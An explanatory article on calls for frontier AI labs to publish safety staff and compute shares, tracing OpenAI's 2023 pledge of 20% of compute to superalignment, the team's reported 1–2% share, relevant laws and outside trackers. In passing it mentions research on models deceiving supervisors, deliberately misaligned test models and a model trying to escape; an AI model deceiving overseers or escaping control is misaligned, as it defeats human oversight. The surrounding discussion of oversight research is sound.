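# Calls for AI labs to disclose safety headcount and compute share

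## What labs are asked to report, and why

Safety headcount and safety compute share measure how much a company that builds advanced AI puts into making it safe. Headcount is the number of people who work on safety, and compute share is the fraction of the company's computing power used for that work. Since 2023, critics, researchers, some legislators and, more recently, a few of the companies themselves have argued that these figures should be public.

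The calls for disclosure are aimed at frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the processing capacity they use to train, test and run those models, usually measured in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users, for example to answer questions or write code. Capabilities research means training stronger models and testing better ways to build them. Safety research is work to make models controllable, understandable or less likely to do harm, such as an experiment on whether a model deceives its supervisors. A chatbot filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes is a product safeguard,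 not safety research, though it can use just as many chips.

Labs are asked to report both headcount and compute because research needs both. People design experiments and interpret the results, and an experiment on a large model may need thousands of chips. The distinction is becoming less clear, as Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, in which case compute also provides research labour. Compute is also scarce. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", and a chip-hour used for safety research can't also be used to serve customers or advance the frontier. The share of compute that goes to safety therefore reflects other uses the lab gave up.

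### Two fractions

Safety headcount is the number of staff whose main work is making AI systems safe. To compare labs of different sizes, one has to turn it into a fraction:

- Safety staff share = staff whose main work is safety ÷ a stated total of staff, on a stated date.
- Safety compute share = compute used for safety work ÷ a stated total of compute, over a stated period.

Each share is meaningful only if the lab states the numerator, the denominator, and the date or period it covers. For example, a hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 do research and 100 work mainly on safety, could report its safety staff as 2.5% of employees or 10% of researchers. Engineers who spend two days a week on safety aren't counted as safety staff in either figure.

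Safety's share of compute is more ambiguous than its share of headcount because there are more plausible totals to divide by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of what a lab might report. Capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, customers 19%, classifiers that watch for misuse 4%, and research that does not add to capabilities another 4%, with most of the rest idle. If the non-capabilities research stands for safety research, the lab could accurately report safety's share as 4% of all compute, just under 6% of research compute, or, counting the misuse classifiers as safety, 8% of all compute.

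The reporting period matters because labs' work is uneven over time and their stock of chips grows fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a single week, 13 to 20 July. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured by then. If that stock doubled, the pledged amount would be 10% of the new total.

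The numerator of the safety share, the work that counts as safety, is the hardest part to define. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a standard definition of capabilities work and concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which work ends up improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that improves capabilities. A lab that reports on itself has an incentive to err the other way, by counting capabilities research as safety work.

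### The case for publishing

The most straightforward argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders check a lab's promises. A lab can say that it will give some portion of its compute to safety, but if the portion stays private, outsiders have only the lab's word or whatever its staff leak. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. A lab could then show credibly what percentage goes to AI research. Lifland is mainly interested in pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland argues that a lab could evade almost any pacing rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The lab's total compute therefore matters as much as the portion given to each use, since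 a lab can distort the share it reports by leaving a data centre out of the total.

Legislators and voters also can't see inside these companies. In a finding attached to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature observes that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Anthropic, itself a developer, similarly argues that the world is considering whether to slow AI down and that the public needs more information to do that. A budget is reasonable evidence of priorities. If a lab's executives describe AI as a danger to humanity and the lab uses 4% of its chips to work on that danger, a legislator might want to ask how it uses the rest.

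People deciding whether to take a safety job want to know how many colleagues they would have, and whether they would get the chips to run their experiments or have to wait while product launches take priority.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracker AI Lab Watch, has argued more generally in a post that when a lab identifies a good action, it should usually announce that it is taking the action and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Stein-Perlman expects this to draw attention to good practice, make the lab more likely to follow through, earn it credit, and push other labs to do the same. The post does not mention headcount or compute, but the principle applies readily to both.

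Some measures would put a lab at a disadvantage if it took them alone but would be worthwhile if every lab took them. Stein-Perlman says a lab should commit to such measures on condition that it gets assurance about the others, and should explain how it could get that assurance. Devoting a large share of compute to safety is probably one of these measures, because every chip taken from capabilities research helps a rival catch up. It's hard to see what could provide the assurance other than independently checked figures from the other labs.

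### Inputs, results and secrets

Headcount and compute measure the effort a lab puts into safety, which may not produce useful results. A hundred people could spend a year on safety research that turns out to be useless, while three people with a good idea and little compute could find something that every lab adopts. Gan's mathematical model of a lab includes a mild version of this. Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from watching its deployed AI systems, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the compute for safety from 5% to 10% of the total therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Few people would expect doubling the compute to double safety, but the exact proportions are Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

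Publishing a number also gives labs a reason to game it. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes standards that prescribe means from standards that set goals, with checks that the company reached them. The speaker argues that a single measure is harder to game when it serves a higher goal. A bare compute target has no such goal, so a lab could meet it by relabelling projects or running wasteful experiments at the end of the quarter.

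Labs are asked to report inputs partly because nobody has a good measure of results. There is no agreed unit of safety, and the result that matters most, a catastrophe that did not happen, looks the same whether the lab was careful or lucky. Inputs can at least be counted, and they are more informative when they are low. A lab whose safety share is near zero has a lot to explain, though a large share proves little. Lifland adds that even rules about results or safeguards often require compute figures, because an auditor who confirms that a lab monitors its AI systems also has to know that the lab isn't running unmonitored ones elsewhere. This seems right, but it supports measuring inputs as well as results, not judging labs by inputs alone.

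The other general worry is that disclosure could help a lab's rivals. The lab's division of compute could show how much effort it is putting into its next model, and a sudden jump in research compute might reveal a large training run. Legislators take trade secrets seriously. The New York State Senate's text lets developers redact them from the safety documents they publish, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.

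But a percentage reveals much less than a chip count, and averaging over a quarter would hide most of the timing. Anthropic has published a safety share anyway. Lifland regards publication as desirable but less essential than verification, so if the figures are too sensitive to publish, a lab could show them to an auditor or a regulator in confidence. That would be enough to police an agreement between labs, but voters and job-seekers would still have to trust someone else's account.

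### How much would be enough

Some people have also proposed what the number should be. The best-known early call came from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, in a 2023–24 paper. Gan reports that they wanted at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is a share of money, not compute, and "ethical use" covers more than safety research. If the target were a third of research compute instead, the lab in Larsen and Dean's example would have to raise safety's share of its chips from 4% to about 23%.

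*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, posted to the forum LessWrong on 19 November 2026 by the pseudonymous contributor ptd (2026), reaches a similar figure by a very different route. It calls for labs to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and one forecasting model puts AI that outdoes the top human experts at 210. The quarter is based on nuclear power, where by ptd's reading safety makes up 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost at the low end.

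The score of 205 seems to come from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Chernobyl's damage is seven or eight doublings above the hack's, which puts the score between 203 and 208.

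ptd admits that the danger assumption is heavily simplified, and the nuclear comparison isn't much sturdier. Engineers understand how reactors fail fairly well, so what they spend on containment is a poor guide to the cost of researching failures that nobody yet understands. ptd's better argument is political. The post concedes that 25% is obviously not enough, and defends it as something labs might actually accept and a precedent for stricter rules later.

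The stricter plans mostly cap capabilities research instead of setting a minimum for safety. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15% of compute from January 2027, and roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway progress once AI does the work of improving AI) by a year. They also illustrate a milder cut, to about 20%, in which most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Research that doesn't add to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%, so even with capabilities research cut this far, the safety share is less than half of what ptd asks for.

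Gan models whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research, comparing the two by how much risk of catastrophe is removed per unit of service that customers lose. In the baseline, taking compute from customers is better by this measure if they would get more than 63.5% of all compute once the dangerous period of AI development is over. Below that share, capabilities research should give up compute as well. The result depends on the starting point. In one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, and with those figures Gan finds that it is better to take compute from capabilities research.

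### What the law requires

California, the European Union and New York have each produced rules for frontier labs, but none of these rules requires a lab to publish its safety headcount or the share of its compute that goes to safety.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The list of required topics in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* begins with technical standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and mitigations. The legislature's official summary, on the page for CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), also lists duties to report safety incidents, send summaries of the risks from internal use of models to the state, and protect whistleblowers. The summary doesn't mention any staff or compute figure. Legislators removed a provision from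 an earlier version of the bill that would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to the subject. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), a signatory's management should ensure that the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate resources, including staff and computing power. The Code sets no amount and does not require signatories to publish what they allocated. Bengio, of the one-third call, nevertheless chaired one of the working groups. The Code is also optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

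New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amended text, large developers must publish a framework much like California's and a report with each new model, and give the state a statement that even names three contact people. The Act uses compute only to determine which models it covers, namely those that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

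Two provisions of the Act could still apply to headcount and compute figures. The first forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab that volunteered an inflated safety share might well break this rule, unless it could show that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The second, section 1429 of the New York State Senate's text, allows the state office in charge of the Act to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The wording looks broad enough for the office to ask for headcount or compute shares by regulation, without new legislation.

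## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote compute to safety on 5 July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, Superalignment, with a four-year deadline to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent).

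The plan depended on compute. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on "vast amounts of compute" so that it could do most of the remaining research. The team also planned to train misaligned models deliberately to check that its methods would detect them.

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the same page. At the top, right after mentioning the new team, it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on aligning superintelligence. In the next sentence, OpenAI calls the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute.

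The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but people soon left them out. Leike included them that month on a podcast, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). But in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to a project he would oversee.

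### What 20% could mean

The pledge is ambiguous even in its full wording. If "compute" means machines, OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 machines for four years. If it means an amount of processing, such as a year's worth of chip-hours, OpenAI promised a fifth of that amount once, to be used at any time before July 2027. A person familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody ever explained which was right. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

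Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute to use in the first year, and this amount doubles every year. The table shows safety's share of each year's total under the three readings and under the popular version, which leaves out "secured to date".

| Reading | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |
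| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | about 0.6% | 20 |
| 2 units a year for three years, then 14 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | about 1.8% | 20 |

The most generous version is fifteen times as large as the least generous, yet a headline could describe any of them as "20% of compute". Under the version in the last row, a lab could also give its safety researchers almost no compute for three years and still meet its pledge.

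OpenAI's real compute grew faster than this. Its chief financial officer put it at 0.2 gigawatts of power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025. These percentages are rough, because Friar's figure is for 2023 as a whole and "secured" might also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered by July but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger.

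### Refused requests

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that in its last few months his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". In the passages Kahn quotes, Leike doesn't say how much compute the team had or was owed.

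Kahn's report appeared in *Fortune* four days later. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told him that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's allocation was far below the promised level. Researchers could request extra capacity between budget meetings, called "flex" compute internally, but leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

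In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If it followed the board fight, OpenAI may have made the pledge in good faith and let it lapse when its main defender lost power. An earlier shortage would make it harder to believe that anyone had budgeted for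 the pledge at all.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, so readers could not judge who was speaking or what grievances they had. The sources said they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. This gave the people best placed to know the team's compute share a strong financial reason to keep quiet, although Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back shares in this way and was changing the agreements. Still, all the sources agreed on the main point, several of the details are specific enough that OpenAI could have denied them, and Leike's public complaint is consistent with them.

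Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That strategy was reasonable, but OpenAI had pledged the compute for a different one.

### The senators' question

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked OpenAI to describe the steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, to state the percentage it was devoting to safety research.

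The question asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes and leave the number out. It also misstated the pledge. "Its computing resources" sounds like all of OpenAI's compute in 2024, about three times what it had in 2023, which would make the pledge harder to meet. But "research on AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, so 20% would be easier to reach.

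Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He wrote that the company had committed to giving AI safety at least 20% of the compute it had secured, "over a multi-year period". He said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not only one team, and that OpenAI was continuing to uphold it. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. Altman repeated the claim on X the next day, in a post that the broadcaster NDTV reproduced. He described the commitment as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for safety efforts "across the entire company". He again left out "secured to date", which, taken literally, makes his promise far larger than Kwon's.

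The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. It did not reserve the compute for a single team, and it stated explicitly that many teams would contribute. The claim that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% goes slightly beyond the text, although OpenAI encouraged that reading by announcing the team and the compute in one sentence.

Kwon's reply misstates what the compute was for. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and described the new team's work as "in addition to" its efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. The 2023 wording therefore excludes product safeguards, such as a filter that stops ChatGPT from helping with fraud, but under Kwon's description OpenAI could count them towards the 20%.

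Kwon also replaced "the next four years" with "a multi-year period", which removes the deadline. Because OpenAI has never published a schedule, it could say it was "continuing to uphold" the pledge at almost any level of compute use in 2024, including the very low level that Kahn's sources described.

### One or two per cent

A figure finally came from the press in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the passage on compute, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI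 disputes this, but in the passage as thezvi quotes it, the denial comes directly after the claim about hardware and doesn't mention the 1 to 2%.

The age of the chips matters because a simple count gives old and new chips equal weight. If the old chips did a third as much work as the new ones, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them old, would have had about 0.7% of the processing power.

The 1 to 2% and the promised 20%, which the business newsletter Tech Brew puts side by side in its summary of the article, may be fractions of different totals, so the team may have received more than a tenth of what it was promised. The pledge was a share of OpenAI's compute in July 2023, while the four people gave a share of "the company's compute", which roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If they meant the 2024 total, the team had the equivalent of 3 to 6% of the 2023 stock. That is still far below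 20%, as Kahn's sources said, but it is close to what the pledge would have required if it meant 5% a year.

OpenAI could have defended itself by saying that the team was getting its 5% a year and the rest would follow. But according to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Five per cent of the 2023 stock was realistic, so her remark makes sense only if both of them understood the pledge as something much bigger. If the account is accurate, it is the best evidence against the modest readings. However, the quoted passage doesn't identify who described the exchange or include a response from Murati.

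Leike also spoke to the magazine under his own name and said the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The four people who reported the share are unnamed, like Kahn's half-dozen, and some of them may be the same people. The team had about 25 members when it closed, and the two reports could come from as few as six of them or as many as about ten. The reports are consistent with each other, and OpenAI could refute them by publishing the quarterly budgets.

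### Testimony and later statements

A few weeks after the article, former OpenAI leaders testified in a federal court in California in a lawsuit brought by co-founder Elon Musk, who claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the trial narrow, which made it a less promising opportunity to establish what had happened to the compute. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

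Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee called by Musk's lawyers, described how OpenAI closed its safety teams as it turned towards products. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI needed huge amounts of compute, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, which reported her evidence, she learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close, but Kahn and WIRED both date the closure to May. Neither witness is reported to have said what share of compute the team received. The jury found for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports, but its verdict has no bearing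 on the pledge.

OpenAI's leaders still talk about safety compute in general terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said of the company's new model that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He didn't say how much, though he did say that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips and had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

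Another 20% figure has since added to the confusion. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, although under Kwon's broad description OpenAI could presumably count the monitoring towards it.

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which work counts, how much compute that work has received each year, and whether OpenAI promised machines or a fixed amount of processing. OpenAI has published none of this. Friar's gigawatt figures are the closest to the first item, and they appeared two and a half years after the announcement, in an essay about revenue.

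The four years end in July 2027, and by then keeping the literal promise will take very little of OpenAI's compute. Based on Friar's figure for 2023, a fifth of OpenAI's machines running for four years would equal about a month of the company's entire 2025 capacity. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, OpenAI could supply all the pledged compute in about five days. OpenAI may well be able to say truthfully that it gave safety the promised amount of compute, even though the team it announced with the pledge closed in 2024 because it lacked influence and, by most accounts, chips.

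## Outside counts and trackers, and how job-seekers use them

Outsiders can count a lab's staff more easily than its chips, because staff put their names on papers, list their employer on public profiles and sometimes announce on X that they are quitting. To estimate what a lab puts into safety, outsiders have therefore mostly counted staff or their publications, and have relied on leaks for information about compute.

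### Staff counts

The widest recent count of lab staff appears in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Mentat's short summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, lists about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

Olson calls the estimate rough. Mentat points out that it doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (which includes content moderation) and policy are different jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 373 build safeguards for products. Suppose also that the labs have 1,000 product engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety, and another 400 people who moderate content. The table shows the totals that different counters would report.

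| What the counter includes | Safety staff | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 223 | 2.0% |
| Research and product safeguards | 373 | 3.4% |
| The same, plus product engineers' time | 473 | 4.3% |
| All of these, plus content moderators | 873 | 7.9% |

The labs employ exactly the same people in every row.

Staff inside product teams are especially easy to miss. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers. Meta told Fortune (2023) that most of them had stayed at the company and now worked directly with product teams. A count by team name would have fallen from about 24 to zero, while a count by type of work might have barely changed. Neither count would show whether an ethics researcher on a product team can still delay a launch.

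To account for part-time safety work, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of people across the whole field, estimated what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff focused on AI safety. Its author conceded that some of these guesses may be too high. A reader asked why the count included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

Labs are also mostly hiring people who don't do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the labs' open roles in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up only 12% and 7%. They don't separate safety from other research, and they warn that one listing may produce ten hires or none. Still, if a lab hires in these proportions, safety's share of its total staff could fall even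 if it loses no safety researchers. Safety's share of research staff would probably be more useful to job-seekers and regulators.

Mentat also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 safety staff between them, fewer than OpenAI alone. That is possible, but using a looser definition of safety staff for OpenAI than for the others would produce the same pattern.

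*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an earlier and much narrower count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. He estimated that of about 30 people at the company who had worked on "AGI safety", only about 16 remained by August. The term refers to ways to keep a future AI with broadly human-level abilities from causing a catastrophe. The article names eight of those who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so readers could check more than half of the implied 14 departures. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record, but gave no number.

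Kokotajlo's estimate is good evidence that many people left, but it is not good evidence of how many safety staff OpenAI had. It follows one group of people and leaves out anyone hired since. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment members had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also had other staff who worked on the safety of its current models. The difference between Kokotajlo's 16 and the 200 or so in Mentat's summary, less than two years later, is probably due more to different definitions than to hiring.

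Departures also get more attention than arrivals. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week in February. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes. New hires rarely post anything similar, so outsiders who follow the news will tend to think safety teams are shrinking even when they aren't.

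### Asking the labs

Google DeepMind has volunteered more about its safety staffing than most labs. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe their team as the company's main one for technical work on existential risk, with one part working on alignment and another, Frontier Safety, on dangerous capabilities. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 by the time they wrote, nearly doubling in under two years.

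When a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked how big the team was, one of its three writers replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Even 50 left out the people who worked on the safety of present-day models. Since 50 is two-thirds more than 30, redrawing the boundary could change the reported size by almost as much as two years of rapid hiring did. The writer added that other boundaries would probably give similar growth rates, so it may be better to ask about growth than size, as long as the lab keeps its definition fixed.

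The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies before publishing each edition of its report card on them, the AI Safety Index. It asks for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each team that works mainly on safety research. It tells companies to count each person once, by primary team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. This definition is better than those used in the outside counts, but hardly any company has supplied the number.

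The table combines the answers that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), December 2025 (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) and July 2026 (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). A dash marks a round with no answers from the company.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4 | No number | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | "Company confidential" | 20–30 | More than 10 |
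| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number |
| Anthropic | – | No number | No number |
| Google DeepMind | – | No number | No number |
| Meta | – | – | No number |

OpenAI and Anthropic answered by listing teams and research topics. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a safety headcount in July that was half its December figure or less, but the two aren't comparable because only the December figure included the team that handles post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour). The July figure, the only number any company gave in the latest round, covers only staff who work on product safety, such as filters and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), which is usually distinguished from safety research.

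xAI's answer in July 2025 was the most candid so far. It reported three people who combined long-term research with model safeguards, and one on product safety. A year later it was one of four companies, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, that did not respond to the survey at all, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's report found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Labs may have drawn the obvious lesson, which is that a small number attracts criticism and a list of team names doesn't.

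### Counting publications

Another approach is to measure what safety researchers produce. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, used each title to estimate how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety estimate to a yes or no, then fitted a curve for each lab to show how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time.

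OpenAI did better than its reputation, and its safety share was rising. Google DeepMind's share rose slightly, though much of its output was about applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's share fell steadily, which surprised the author most. The author concluded that someone who judged the labs only by their current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. A cross-posted version adds that the labs' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so any ranking is uncertain.

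The decline at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study seems to have missed, and listed about 15 examples. If half of the 86 posts in the sample were about safety, adding 15 more would raise the share from 50% to 57%. If most of the missing posts are recent, including them could flatten or even reverse the trend. The author accepted the point and planned a second version.

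Google DeepMind's result has a different problem. The company publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which makes safety look like a small part of its work even if it is a large part of its frontier-model research. The author also warned against comparing an index of papers with a company's front-page blog.

The same reader who raised the science papers also objected, more damagingly, that labs seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A lab with 100 projects, for example, might have 20 on safety. If it published all of those and a quarter of the others, half of its publications would be about safety, although safety was only a fifth of its research. The author had expected successful capabilities work to be published after perhaps six months. The reader replied that it mostly isn't, and that only private data could answer the question. This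 seems right, and it means that a lab can raise the safety share of its publications by publishing less of its capabilities work.

A publication count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, as the author acknowledges. Titles can mislead too. The title *Subliminal Learning*, from one of the Anthropic safety posts the reader listed, could refer to almost anything.

### Scorecards

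Zach Stein-Perlman's tracker, AI Lab Watch, was broader. Stein-Perlman listed things labs could do to make AI safer, scored each lab on what it had publicly done, and rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025. By July of that year, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning how to handle dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, Google DeepMind scored highest with 26%, followed by Anthropic with 14%, while OpenAI and xAI scored zero.

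These percentages look more precise than they are. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the rebuilt version, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. One reader called it silly to score companies on guesswork, questioned what 37% or 50% meant, and asked Stein-Perlman to drop the percentages. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing, and than any existing substitute. That was fair for anyone who clicked through to the reasons behind a score, but someone who only compared the totals could easily have read too much into them.

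A separate page on the site records the labs' commitments on safety and extreme risks. When AI Lab Watch announced the page, it also listed some good commitments that no lab had yet made, such as stopping deployment of a model that had demonstrably tried to escape, making concrete plans for external auditors, and never using non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from publishing their concerns. Recording commitments makes it harder for a lab to reword a promise quietly, as OpenAI did when it changed "four years" to "a multi-year period". Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, leaving open the possibility of returning or handing it over, so a job-seeker who consults the scorecard now will find information that is more than a year old.

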